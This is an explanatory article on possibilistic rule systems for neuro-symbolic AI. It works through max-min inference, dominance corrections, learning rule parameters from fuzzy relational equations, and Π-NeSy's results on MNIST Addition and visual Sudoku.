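The formula for "not both" follows from the max axiom, because a compound premise fails if either part fails, so the premise is exactly as certain as its less certain part. The formula for "both" assumes that the parts don't interact. If they do, the result can be too high, as with "cat or fox" and "dog or fox" in the photograph example.

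At least one of the two results is always 1. If both parts have possibility 1, so does their conjunction. If one part has a lower possibility, its negation has possibility 1, and so does "not both".

Suppose that the degrees are (1, 0.6) for job security and (1, 0.2) for intellectual speculation. The compound premise then has the degrees (1, 0.6). Baaj combines this premise with the degrees (1, 0.5) for "likes meeting people" and (0.2, 1) for "is fond of creation". The output is one of seven professions or "other". Each rule gives the professions in its conclusion the degree max(π(p), s) and all other output values the degree max(π(¬p), r). The final degree of a profession is the minimum over the rules:

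| Profession | Meeting people | Creation | Job security | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| professor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| businessman, lawyer, doctor | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| other | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| researcher | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| engineer, architect | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The system recommends becoming a professor, with certainty 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

Duplicating a rule doesn't change the minimum, which is useful when several rules rest on the same evidence. If we multiplied the degrees, a copy of the job-security rule would lower the businessman's degree from 0.6 to 0.36 without any new information. But the minimum depends only on the rule that gives the lowest degree. Researcher and engineer both end up at 0.2, although the job-security rule counts against the engineer but not the researcher.

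### The partition and the matrix

Businessman, lawyer and doctor share a row in the table because no rule distinguishes them. In general, the conclusions of the rules divide the output values into cells, and two values are in the same cell if every conclusion contains both or neither of them. The rule about meeting people first splits the eight values into {professor, businessman, lawyer, doctor} and {engineer, researcher, architect, other}. The rule about creation then separates "other" from engineer, researcher and architect. Finally, the job-security rule separates professor and researcher from their respective groups, which leaves five cells.

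The whole inference can then take the form of a matrix product. The matrix has one row for each cell and two columns for each rule. If the rule's conclusion contains the cell, the two entries are s and 1, and otherwise they are 1 and r. The input vector lists π(p) and π(¬p) for each rule. The min-max product takes the maximum of each entry in the row and the corresponding input, and then the minimum of the results. For {businessman, lawyer, doctor}, the row is (1, 1, 1, 0.4, 1, 0.3) and the input is (1, 0.5, 0.2, 1, 1, 0.6), so the degree is

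min(max(1, 1), max(1, 0.5), max(1, 0.2), max(0.4, 1), max(1, 1), max(0.3, 0.6)) = 0.6

The fixed 1s do not affect the minimum, so each rule contributes a single number, given in the table above. Because the matrix contains only the rule parameters and the vector contains only the information about the current case, a program can build the matrix once and reuse it for every person or image.

### Chaining rule sets

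The conclusions of one set of rules can be the premises of another. In the career example, further rules predict whether the salary will be low, average or high. Under these rules, professors and researchers earn rather little (r = 0.7, s = 1), engineers, lawyers and architects have an average or high salary (r = 0.2, s = 0.8), and businessmen and doctors have a high one (r = 0.4, s = 0.6).

The possibility of a premise such as "professor or researcher" is the highest degree among the professions it names, here max(1, 0.2) = 1. Its negation has possibility 0.6, because of the businessman, lawyer and doctor. Applying the three salary rules gives the following degrees:

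| Premise | π(p), π(¬p) | low | average | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| professor or researcher | 1, 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| engineer, lawyer or architect | 0.6, 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| businessman or doctor | 0.6, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| minimum | | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

So the salary is low with certainty 0.3. Lawyers and businessmen belong to the same cell but appear in different premises. This causes no difficulty because all members of a cell have the same degree, and the possibility of a premise is the highest degree of any cell it overlaps. *Inférence min-max pour un système à base de règles possibilistes* (Baaj, Poli and colleagues, 2021) represents such a chain as a neural network that computes minima and maxima.

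### Are the two digits the same?

Baaj and Marquis use a chain of this kind to decide whether two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, are the same. In one example, the network assigns the digits 0 and 1 the probabilities (0.995, 0.005) for the first image and (0.02, 0.98) for the second. The antipignistic transformation turns these into the possibility degrees (1, 0.01) and (0.04, 1).

Four rules of the form "if the first image shows a 0, the pair is (0, 0) or (0, 1)" connect the images to the possible pairs of digits. All have r = s = 0, so the possibility of a pair is simply the smaller of its two digits' degrees:

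| Pair | Possibility | Probability, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | min(1, 0.04) = 0.04 | 0.0199 |
| (0, 1) | min(1, 1) = 1 | 0.9751 |
| (1, 0) | min(0.01, 0.04) = 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| (1, 1) | min(0.01, 1) = 0.01 | 0.0049 |

Two more rules, also with r = s = 0, connect the pairs to the answers "same" and "different". "Different" has possibility max(1, 0.01) = 1 and "same" has max(0.04, 0.01) = 0.04, so the digits are different with certainty 0.96.

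The probabilistic calculation adds where the possibilistic one takes the maximum. "Same" has probability 0.0199 + 0.0049 = 0.0248, and "different" has 0.9752. Both methods favour "different" here, and the possibility of 0.04 for "same" is a correct upper bound on its probability.

The rules allow every pair of digits, so they can't correct a confident misreading. In another example, both images show a 0, but the network reads one of them as a 1, and the degrees are (1, 0.01) and (0.05, 1). The system concludes that the digits are different with certainty 0.95.

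### The cost of an inference

The probability of a conclusion is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations in which it holds. Two images with two classes each have four combinations, but n images with ten classes each have 10ⁿ. The general form of this task is weighted model counting, which computes the total weight of all the truth assignments that satisfy a logical formula. It is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary formula, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Baaj and Marquis point out that DeepProbLog, which combines neural networks with probabilistic logic programs, relies on weighted model counting, and that systems of this kind commonly use approximations.

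Inference in a possibilistic rule system needs only the partition of the output values and a min-max product. Baaj's original construction generated 2ⁿ subsets of the output values for n rules and deleted the empty ones at the end. Baaj and Marquis discard empty subsets after each rule, so the number of cells never exceeds the number of output values. They prove that with d output values, this takes at most 3·d·n/2 operations. For example, two digit images with ten classes each require 20 rules and have 100 possible pairs of digits, so the bound is 3,000 operations. The original construction would generate more than a million subsets.

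The polynomial bound depends on the simple form of the rules and an explicit list of output values, as well as on the use of maxima instead of sums. If the rules could be arbitrary logical constraints, finding the possibility of a conclusion would mean searching for the most possible combination that satisfies them. This search is NP-hard because it includes satisfiability as a special case.

That list can be too long to write down. The sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ possible values. Baaj and Marquis therefore add the numbers digit by digit with a carry, which requires 32 rules per position and never more than 200 output values in one rule set. They note that two other neuro-symbolic systems, DeepSoftLog and A-NeSI, also compute the sum this way and scale linearly with the number of digits. Probabilistic inference can also be efficient here, because if the digits are independent,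 we can compute the probability of each carry exactly from that of the previous one. Weighted model counting is #P-hard in the worst case, but many practical problems have a structure that avoids it.

### Small doubts do not add up

With maxima and minima, many small doubts never add up to a large one. In the two-digit example, the possibility of "same" depends only on the pair (0, 0), not on (1, 1). It was still an upper bound on the probability because the antipignistic transformation is cautious. The most specific transformation gives the degrees (1, 0.005) and (0.02, 1), so the possibility of "same" is only 0.02, below its probability of 0.0248. Dominance can therefore fail with two images, even though the rules are fully certain and the degrees for each image dominate the network's probabilities.

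The error grows with the number of inputs, as with the hundred independent reports in the discussion of Walley's objection. If 100 independent predictions are each correct with probability 0.99, the most specific transformation and the minimum rule give a certainty of 0.99 that all of them are correct, although the probability is only about 0.37. The possibility that at least one is wrong is then 0.01, which fails as an upper bound because the probability is about 0.63. The antipignistic transformation helps little, because its certainty for each prediction is still at least 0.98.

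The minimum would be correct if the predictions were always wrong together, since all 100 would then be correct with probability 0.99. Hose (2022), in *Possibilistic Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, describes two other situations in which it is justified. One is when at most one input has degrees other than 0 and 1, so no second input adds uncertainty. The other is when an expert derives the degrees for each variable from a single possibility distribution over all the variables, because the minimum is then never lower than the expert's own degree for a combination of values. Softmax outputs for separate images don't come from such a distribution. Hose agrees with earlier authors that the minimum rarely preserves dominance, especially when the variables are independent.

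### Joint degrees that preserve dominance

The minimum rule is part of Zadeh's extension principle, the usual method for passing possibility degrees through a function of several variables. *Possibilistic calculus as a conservative counterpart to probabilistic calculus* (Hose and Hanss, 2019) proposes two simple modifications of this principle so that it gives meaningful results for credal sets. Hose proves that the following two corrections restore dominance.

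Each of n inputs has a possibility distribution that dominates its probability distribution. For a given combination of outcomes, one from each input, let m be the smallest of the n possibility degrees. Let S be the set of all combinations whose smallest degree is at most m. A combination belongs to S exactly when at least one of its outcomes has a degree of m or less. By dominance, each input has such an outcome with probability at most m.

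If we know nothing about how the inputs depend on each other, we can still add up these n probabilities, so S has probability at most n·m. The corrected degree of the combination is therefore

min(1, n·m)

If the inputs are independent, we can do better. Each input has an outcome with a degree above m with probability at least 1 − m, so all of them do with probability at least (1 − m)ⁿ. The probability of S is then at most

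1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

which is the corrected degree for independent inputs.

Dominance now holds for every event. Each event lies entirely within the set S for its combination with the largest m, because its other combinations have the same or a smaller m. The event's probability is therefore no higher than that combination's corrected degree, which is also the event's possibility.

For predictions that are each correct with probability 0.99, the formulas give the following certainties that all n are correct, using the most specific transformation:

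| n | Minimum | Independent | Unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0 |

The certainty for independent predictions equals the probability that all of them are correct. The 0 for unknown dependence can also be accurate. Suppose exactly one of the 100 predictions is wrong every time, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Then each is correct with probability 0.99, but they are never all correct. Real errors probably lie between these cases, because a single network that reads all the images may make similar mistakes on similar handwriting.

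Both corrections increase with m, so they never reverse the order of two combinations, although the cap at 1 can create ties. When all the rules have r = s = 0, a program can therefore do the inference with minima and maxima and correct the result at the end. In the two-digit example with the most specific transformation, the correction raises the possibility of "same" from 0.02 to 0.0396 for independent images and to 0.04 for unknown dependence, both above the probability of 0.0248. The correction makes the stated certainty more reliable but doesn't improve the answers.

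An uncertain rule counts as another source of doubt. In the earlier pet-collar example, the premise was wrong with probability 0.2 and the rule failed with probability 0.1. Max-min inference gave "no collar" a possibility of 0.2, although its probability was 0.28. If we treat the premise and the rule as two sources with unknown dependence, the possibility rises to 0.4.

### What the corrections lose

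A corrected degree depends only on the smallest degree in the combination, so with 100 independent predictions, "all 100 are wrong" has the same possibility as "exactly one is wrong", 0.63, although its probability is at most 10⁻²⁰⁰. As the number of inputs grows, the correction raises every degree above 0 toward 1. With 50 independent inputs, a smallest degree of 0.1 becomes 0.995. Hose suggests that with many variables one might as well record only which outcomes are possible at all.

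Other formulas for independent inputs lose different information. *On the connection between probability boxes and possibility measures* (Troffaes, Miranda and Destercke, 2011) derives joint possibility measures using probability boxes, which are pairs of lower and upper cumulative distribution functions. Hose credits the paper with showing that Mⁿ, where M is the largest degree in the combination, is an adequate joint degree under one form of independence. This is because, much as above, the probability that all n inputs have outcomes with a degree of M or less is at most Mⁿ. Hose also considers the product x of the degrees, which for two inputs leads to x(1 − ln x). The same formula appears in Fisher's method for combining the p-values of independent tests.

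We can compare the formulas on the two-digit example, again with the most specific transformation:

| Pair | Probability | From the smallest degree | From the product | From the largest degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0199 | 0.0396 | 0.0982 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |
| (1, 1) | 0.0049 | 0.0100 | 0.0315 | 1 |

The formula based on the largest degree lowers the possibility of only (1, 0), the pair that contradicts the network's classification of both images. It leaves "same" fully possible, so it can't be used to answer the question. The formula based on the smallest degree is the best of the three for "same" but the worst for (1, 0). Hose prefers it for most purposes, partly because it makes later calculations easier.

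The number of corrections also matters. With unknown dependence, combining three inputs in one step multiplies the smallest degree by 3. If we combine two first and then add the third, the multiplier can be 2 or 4, depending on where the smallest degree is. In a long chain, repeated doubling soon makes everything fully possible. Hose therefore advises using as few corrections as possible and, when the probabilities are known, computing the joint probabilities before converting them to possibilities. For the two digits, this would give "same" a possibility of 0.0249 under the most specific transformation, just above its probability of 0.0248. But computing joint probabilities requires summing over all combinations, which is why probabilistic inference takes so much computation.

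### Ties

Baaj and Marquis take the output value with the highest degree as the system's answer. They draw no conclusion if several values share the highest degree, and they count such a tie as an error in their tests on digit addition.

In one of the two-digit examples, the possibility degrees for the digits 0 and 1 are (1, 1) for the first image and (0.1, 1) for the second. The digit pairs (0, 1) and (1, 1) then both have possibility 1, and so do "different" and "same". The antipignistic transformation gives the degrees (1, 1) only when the two probabilities are equal, so each digit has probability 0.5 for the first image. "Same" and "different" therefore also have probability 0.5 each, and a probabilistic system would have no better reason to choose between them.

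Other ties come from the rules. For someone who certainly doesn't like meeting people, isn't fond of creation and isn't looking for job security, only the rule about creation has an s below 1, so only that rule lowers any possibilities. The engineer, researcher and architect have possibility 0.2, and the other five output values all have possibility 1. A probabilistic system could choose among those five by how common each profession is, but it would need the frequencies as additional input.

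Near-ties are more frequent than exact ties and easier to overlook. If the first image had probabilities (0.499, 0.501), its degrees would be (0.998, 1), and the system would answer "same" with certainty 0.002. A program that reports only the top answer would present this answer like any other. It is safer to require a minimum certainty before accepting an answer.

### Conflicting rules

Rules can also leave no outcome with degree 1. Suppose somebody certainly likes meeting people and is certainly fond of creation, but isn't looking for job security. The rule about meeting people gives degree 1 to professor, businessman, lawyer and doctor, and 0.3 to everything else. The rule about creation gives degree 1 to three professions and 0.4 to everything else. No profession is in both conclusions, so the minimum is 0.4 for the first four professions and 0.3 for everything else.

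The result is inconsistent because the four professions that involve meeting people have possibility 0.4 but necessity 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and necessity should never exceed possibility. Baaj and colleagues show that this is avoided if and only if at least one non-empty cell has degree 1, meaning that there is an output value whose possibility no rule lowers below 1.

A person can be both sociable and creative. The conflict arises because the sentence "recommended professions are professor, businessman, lawyer or doctor" probably means that these professions are suitable, whereas the possibilistic rule excludes all others. Weisbrod and Spott warned against this confusion. The best fix is to rewrite the rules, for example by applying the rule about meeting people only to those who aren't fond of creation, or by adding professions that suit both interests to both conclusions.

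Baaj and Marquis mention another repair, which is to add an output value only to keep the distribution normalised. They propose it for single incoherent rules. For example, if a rule's conclusion contains every output value, all of them have the degree max(π(p), s), which may be below 1. When it is, an extra value outside the conclusion has degree 1. The same idea can work for a conflict between two rules if the extra value belongs to both conclusions. In the career example, the extra value would have possibility 1 and would mean "no listed profession fits".

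We can also renormalise the degrees. On an ordinal scale, we raise the highest degree to 1 and leave the others unchanged, so the four professions have possibility 1 and the rest keep 0.3. On a numerical scale, we divide all degrees by the highest one, so the four professions again have possibility 1 and the rest have 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The certainty of the four professions is then 0.7 with the first method and 0.25 with the second. We must repair the result in some way before a second set of rules can use it, because the formulas max(π(p), s) and max(π(¬p), r) assume that the premise degrees are normalised.

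Renormalising can hide an error in the network or the background knowledge. The rules for the two digits never conflict as long as all four pairs are allowed, because the pair of each image's most possible digit always has degree 1. But suppose we know that the digits are different and remove (0, 0) and (1, 1) from the list. If the images have the degrees (1, 0.01) and (1, 0.04), the network classifies both as 0. The pair (0, 1) then has possibility 0.04 and (1, 0) has 0.01. Ordinal renormalisation makes (0, 1) certain to degree 0.99, although the network's output made it almost impossible. Bayesian conditioning has a similar effect and gives (0, 1) a probability of about 0.80. In both cases, the low value before renormalisation is evidence that the network or the background knowledge is wrong, so a program should record it before renormalising.

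## Learning rule parameters from data, and results on image-based reasoning tasks

A program can also estimate r and s from examples, such as records of animals with their species and whether they wore a collar. Most machine-learning systems fit parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the error changes with each parameter and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Baaj and Marquis instead solve a system of equations, because minimum and maximum are not differentiable.

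This reason isn't decisive, because their digit-recognition network also takes maxima in several layers and still learns by gradient descent. A larger difficulty is that r and s act as thresholds, so small changes to them often have no effect. The gradient is then 0 and doesn't show which way to adjust them. Solving equations can still work in this case, since the solution may be a range of values.

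### One example as a system of equations

The formulas for learning are the ones used for inference, but now r and s are unknown. A training example supplies the premise degrees and a target, which is the possibility distribution that the rules should produce. If the premise degrees are (1, 0.2) and the target is 1 for "collar" and 0.5 for "no collar", the equations are

1 = max(1, s)

0.5 = max(0.2, r)

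The solution is r = 0.5, and s can be anything. If the target for "no collar" is 0.2, any r from 0 to 0.2 works. If it is 0.1, no r works, because the maximum can't fall below 0.2.

With several rules, there is one equation for each output value u (or each cell, if the rules don't distinguish some values):

target(u) = minimum over all rules i of max(premise degree, parameter)

The premise degree and parameter are π(p_i) and s_i if the conclusion of rule i contains u, and π(¬p_i) and r_i if it doesn't. Such equations have been studied for half a century. *Chebyshev distances associated to the second members of systems of Max-product/Lukasiewicz Fuzzy* (2023) traces their use in artificial intelligence to work that Sanchez published in 1976 and 1977. Sanchez's test for whether a solution exists takes three steps here:

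1. For each s_i, find the highest target among the output values in the rule's conclusion. For each r_i, find the highest target among the values outside it.
2. If the premise degree that goes with the parameter is below this target, set the parameter equal to the target. Otherwise set it to 0.
3. Insert the parameters into the equations. The system is consistent, meaning that it has a solution, exactly when they reproduce every target.

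The test works because each target is a minimum, so every term in its equation must be at least that high. Step 2 finds the lowest parameters that achieve this, and any solution must have parameters at least as high. Raising a parameter never lowers a result, so if the lowest parameters give a result above its target, all higher ones do too.

When the system is consistent, the candidates from step 2 are its lowest solution. Baaj and Marquis prove that the targets from step 1 also form a solution, as does everything between the two. For the collar rule with a target of 0.2 for "no collar", the lowest solution is r = s = 0, and the solution from step 1 is r = 0.2 and s = 1.

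They use the lowest solution, which makes every rule as certain as the data permit. For information from people, Dubois and Prade advised excluding nothing without a reason, which would favour high parameters instead.

### The smallest change that makes a system solvable

Real examples rarely fit exactly. Take the four rules from the earlier two-digit example, which connect the images to the possible pairs. Rules 1 and 2 are about a 0 and a 1 in the first image, and rules 3 and 4 are about the same digits in the second. One training example has the degrees (1, 0.01) and (0.04, 1), and its correct pair is (0, 1). The target is 1 for the correct pair and 0 for the other three. For the pair (0, 0), this gives the equation

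0 = min(max(1, s₁), max(1, r₂), max(0.04, s₃), max(0.04, r₄))

No parameters can satisfy it, since every term is at least 0.04. Likewise, the degrees of (1, 0) and (1, 1) can't go below 0.01. The nearest target the rules can produce therefore has 0.04 for (0, 0), 0.01 for (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (0, 1). The largest change to any degree is 0.04.

This number is the Chebyshev distance of the system. In general, it is

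∇ = minimum over all solvable targets d of (maximum over u of |target(u) − d(u)|)

Only the target may change, not the premise degrees. Baaj found a formula that gives ∇ directly, without a search through the infinitely many solvable targets. The distance is 0 exactly when the system is consistent, as *Approximate matrices of systems of max-min fuzzy relational equations* (2025) notes for systems with the two operations swapped.

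The smallest change that makes a target solvable sometimes raises one degree and lowers another. Suppose both images certainly show a 0, and the target gives (1, 1) a possibility of 0.005 and (0, 1) a possibility of 0. The rules then cannot make (1, 1) more possible than (0, 1). The nearest solvable target gives both a possibility of 0.0025, so the distance is 0.0025.

When the target has a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the correct answer keeps the highest degree if the distance ∇ is below 0.5. Its degree is then at least 1 − ∇, which is above 0.5, and every other degree is at most ∇, which is below 0.5. At a distance of 0.5 or more, another answer can tie with the correct one or overtake it.

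### Selecting and combining examples

Baaj and Marquis keep an example only if its distance is below a chosen threshold, and then replace its target with the lowest of the nearest solvable ones. They illustrate this with four pairs of images and a threshold of 0.05:

| Degrees for 0 and 1, first image | Degrees for 0 and 1, second image | Correct pair | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.01 | 0.04, 1 | (0, 1) | 0.04 |
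| 0.03, 1 | 0.02, 1 | (1, 1) | 0.03 |
| 1, 1 | 0.1, 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0.01 | 0.05, 1 | (0, 0) | 1 |

The pairs with distances of 0.04 and 0.03 remain. Because the unknown parameters are the same for every example, the program can stack the two sets of equations into one large system and solve it. The lowest solution sets all eight parameters to 0, so the paper concludes that the rules are certain.

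The data do not support that conclusion for every rule. Another reported solution has r₃ = 1, which makes the rule "if the second image shows a 0, the pair is (0, 0) or (1, 0)" worthless. Both remaining examples have a 1 in the second image, so they provide no evidence about this rule. A learned value of 0 can therefore mean either that many examples support a rule or that no example tested it.

Examples with solvable targets can still conflict after stacking. The program then computes a distance for the combined system and solves the nearest consistent one. Suppose one expert gives "no collar" a possibility of 0.3 for an animal that is certainly a pet, and another gives 0.5. The compromise is r = 0.4, with a distance of 0.1. The compromise would also be 0.4 if 99 experts said 0.3 and only one said 0.5, because the distance depends on the largest change, not on how many examples need to change.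 A single outlier can move a parameter as much as a large group can, so it is important to select the examples carefully beforehand.

If one set of rules provides input to another, the program learns the earlier set first, applies it to the examples, and uses the results as premise degrees for the later set. In the two-digit example, the rules that decide between "same" and "different" get the same four distances as before, and their parameters are again 0. This procedure needs a target at every stage, including intermediate ones.

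### Does the distance measure data quality?

Baaj and Marquis present the distance as a measure of how reliable a training example is, provided that the rules are well specified. For their digit rules, it has a simpler meaning. When r = s = 0, the rules produce the lowest degrees that any parameters allow, and at least one pair of digits has degree 1. The distance is then the highest degree of any incorrect pair, or

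∇ = 1 − N(correct pair)

So the distance is low when the network is confident and its prediction matches the label. It also depends on the conversion. In the example with distance 0.04, the most specific transformation would give 0.02. A distance of 1 can have several causes. In the table, one pair has this distance because the network's output for the first image is ambiguous, and another because the network confidently classifies a correctly labelled 0 as a 1.

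In their experiments, the share of training examples that counted as reliable depended heavily on the network. For sums of two single digits, with the antipignistic transformation and the same threshold, about 36% of the examples counted as reliable for the rules that combine the digits. With a different network, trained on images from the same collection for 130 passes through the data instead of 20, the share was 99.7%, although accuracy on new images was slightly lower. The longer training had made the network almost certain about images it had already seen.

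Badly written rules also raise the distance, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose somebody writes "if the pair is (0, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 1), the digits are the same" and "if the pair is (1, 0), the digits are different". For a perfectly clear 0 followed by a 1, correctly labelled "different", the rules give "same" a possibility of 1 whatever their parameters, so the distance is 1. The selection then discards the example as unreliable. All the remaining examples fit the rules, and the program learns r = s = 0 for rules that are wrong about every pair (0, 1).

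Genuine exceptions drop out too. If an animal is certainly a pet and has no collar, the target is 0 for "collar" and 1 for "no collar". But the collar rule gives "collar" the degree max(1, s) = 1, so the distance is again 1 and the example is dropped. Even if a third of all pets had no collar, the program would learn r = 0 from the others. Raising the threshold above 1 to keep every example doesn't help, because the correction then changes the exception's target to "collar". Learning such an uncertain rule requires graded targets, such as a possibility of 0.3 for "no collar".

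The choice of operation can also affect whether the same data appear flawed. *Maximal Consistent Subsystems of Max-T Fuzzy Relational Equations* (2023) compares systems that have the same numbers but combine them differently. The distance is 0 with the minimum, about 0.083 with the product, and 0.1 with the Łukasiewicz operation max(0, x + y − 1). A large distance is a good reason to inspect an example, but it doesn't show whether the label, the network or the rules are at fault.

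### Feedback to the network

If the rule parameters and the desired conclusion are known, one can also solve the equations for the premise degrees. Suppose the network classifies two images as a 0 and a 1, but the correct pair is (1, 0). With r = s = 0, the solution requires the degrees (0, 1) for the first image and (1, 0) for the second. The inverse antipignistic transformation turns these degrees into probabilities, here also (0, 1) and (1, 0), which could serve as new training targets for the network.

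This works because the correct pair determines both digits. If the only feedback is that the digits are the same, (0, 0) and (1, 1) should both be fully possible and the other two pairs impossible. No possibility degrees assigned to the digits in each image separately can produce this result. Both digits would need possibility 1 in both images, and taking the minimum would then make all four pairs fully possible. The program would have to choose between (0, 0) and (1, 1) before it could correct the network. Baaj and Marquis leave a learning method based on this feedback for future work, and their experiments don't use it.

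### Adding handwritten numbers

The main test is MNIST Addition, in which a system receives images of two handwritten numbers and must output their sum. The numbers have 1, 2, 4, 15 or 100 digits. An answer counts as correct only if every digit of the sum is right.

To read the digits, the researchers trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. Its accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images averaged 99.52% over ten training runs on the 60,000 training images. For the addition task, they trained new networks on 50,000 images and kept 10,000 for choosing thresholds. Each test image appeared in only one sum, so there were 5,000 test sums of single-digit numbers but only 50 of 100-digit numbers. They repeated the procedure ten times for each number length.

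The scores of the other systems come from earlier papers that followed the same protocol. Logic Tensor Networks use logical constraints to guide a network's training. NeurASP, DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog connect networks to extended forms of logic programming, and NeuPSL attaches weights to rules. The remaining systems are Embed2Sym, A-NeSI and DeepSoftLog. The table gives mean accuracy in percent. Its last row, calculated here for comparison, is the probability of reading all the digits correctly if each reading is independent and 99.52% accurate.

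| System | 1 digit | 2 digits | 4 digits | 15 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 80.5 | 77.5 | timeout | – | – |
| NeuPSL | 97.3 | 93.9 | timeout | – | – |
| DeepProbLog | 97.2 | 95.2 | timeout | – | – |
| NeurASP | 97.3 | 93.9 | timeout | – | – |
| DeepStochLog | 97.9 | 96.4 | 92.7 | timeout | – |
| Embed2Sym | 97.6 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 60.5 | timeout |
| A-NeSI | 97.7 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 75.9 | overflow |
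| DeepSoftLog | 98.4 | 96.6 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 25.6 |
| Π-NeSy, antipignistic | 99.0 | 97.9 | 96.2 | 86.6 | 34.2 |
| Π-NeSy, most specific | 98.9 | 98.0 | 95.9 | 87.1 | 35.8 |
| Digit reading alone | 99.0 | 98.1 | 96.2 | 86.6 | 38.2 |

Π-NeSy has the highest accuracy at every length, and its results almost equal those expected from digit reading alone. The gap at 100 digits is within the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was about 5 percentage points.

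The results match because, if each image has a single most probable digit, that digit has possibility 1 and all others have less. With r = s = 0, the most possible sum is then the sum of the most probable digits. An ordinary program that added the network's best guesses for the images would give the same answers, as would any conversion that preserves the ranking of the digits. Baaj and Marquis describe the most specific transformation as slightly more effective for 15 and 100 digits, but the difference more likely comes from variation in the trained networks and test sums.

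The learned parameters made no difference either. Setting them all to 0 by hand and repeating the experiments with the same random seeds gave identical results. The threshold search had always chosen the smallest of its 30 candidates, about 0.00000004, which left only examples where the network was almost perfectly certain. With correct rules, such examples can't produce parameters noticeably above 0.

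On a MacBook Air, learning took about half an hour for single digits and 20 minutes for 100-digit numbers, which had far fewer training examples. Inference took 0.002 seconds per sum for single digits and 0.18 seconds for 100-digit numbers. This speed is an advantage over the systems that timed out, although A-NeSI and DeepSoftLog also scale linearly.

Accuracy fell sharply when the network had only 2,500 training images. It was about 94% for single digits, 80% for four digits, 40% for 15 and 1% or less for 100. The rules still added perfectly, but they could not correct the network's additional misreadings.

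### Checking Sudoku grids

In the visual Sudoku task, a system sees a completely filled grid of digit images and must decide whether it is valid, meaning that no digit occurs twice in a row, column or box. The rules in Π-NeSy compare every two cells that must differ. A 4×4 grid has 56 such pairs and needs 449 rules, while a 9×9 grid has 810 pairs and needs 14,581. For each grid size, Baaj and Marquis made ten data sets, each with 200 training grids and 100 test grids, half of them valid. They again took the other systems' accuracies from earlier papers:

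| System | 4×4 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network alone | 51.5 | 51.2 |
| NeuPSL | 89.7 | 51.5 |
| A-NeSI | 89.8 | 62.3 |
| DeepSoftLog | 94.2 | 65.0 |
| Π-NeSy, antipignistic | 96.8 | 73.3 |
| Π-NeSy, most specific | 96.1 | 74.1 |

Guessing would give 50%. Digit-reading accuracy again explains the Π-NeSy results. Misreading one digit in a valid grid always creates a repetition, so the system accepts a valid grid only if it reads every digit correctly, apart from rare combinations of errors. For 9×9 grids, the digit network was 99.09% accurate with the antipignistic version, which gives about a 48% chance of reading all 81 digits correctly. Misreadings seldom remove every repetition from an invalid grid, so the system should reject nearly all of them. Averaging 48% for valid grids and 100% for invalid grids gives 74%, close to the reported results, so the system probably rejects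 about half of all valid 9×9 grids. The same calculation gives 96.7% for 4×4 grids.

Learning took about two and a half minutes for 4×4 grids and almost two and a half hours for 9×9 grids, which also needed 6.7 gigabytes of memory. Checking a grid took 0.03 seconds for 4×4 and 0.6 to 0.7 seconds for 9×9. With only ten training grids, accuracy was about 73% for 4×4 but 51% for 9×9, which is hardly better than guessing. Setting all parameters to 0 by hand again gave the same results as learning them.

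### Labels, networks and newer results

The comparison systems had a harder learning problem in at least some cases. *DPNL* (2026), which introduces an exact method for combining networks with probabilistic logic, describes MNIST Addition as a task in which the training data give the sum but not the individual digits. Its comparisons include DeepProbLog and A-NeSI. Baaj and Marquis instead trained their network on the correct digit for every image, and also gave the rules targets for the carries and the digits of the sum. For Sudoku, they also used a label for each of the 16,200 images in the 9×9 training grids, whereas a system that learns only from whether each grid is valid has 200 labels.

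A network can learn to read digits when its only training labels are their sums. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) points out that if the data include all combinations of two digits, only one reading of the images makes every sum correct. The network then can't succeed by consistently confusing one digit with another. But it still has to infer the digits from the sums, which the other systems' methods are designed to do and Π-NeSy doesn't attempt.

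The networks also differed. According to *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers in this field usually use LeNet, a small convolutional network. Baaj and Marquis used a larger network for their main results, but also ran the addition task with DeepSoftLog's LeNet. With LeNet, they got 98.7% for single digits, 82% for 15 digits, and 29.4% or 26.8% for 100 digits, depending on the conversion. They conclude that a digit network combined with a rule system outperforms the full DeepSoftLog system.

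However, the network was the best of ten trained copies, chosen by performance on a validation set. It classified 99.35% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.20% for the average copy. Since the rules only add up the network's best guesses, we can estimate that an average copy would have scored about 79% for 15 digits and 20% for 100. DeepSoftLog scored 77.1% and 25.6%. The digit network, its labels and the choice among trained copies can therefore explain the lead without any contribution from possibility theory.

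Researchers have since tested longer problems. *CTSketch* (2025) covers sums of up to 1,024 single digits and solving 9×9 Sudoku puzzles with empty cells, a different task from checking a full grid. *Casper* (2026) covers sums of 1,024 single digits and addition of two 256-digit numbers, both with full supervision. For the sums of single digits, it uses 0.995ⁿ as a reference for n images, the same kind of calculation as in the last row of the addition table. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* notes that multi-digit addition has no standard data set, so small differences between papers mean little.

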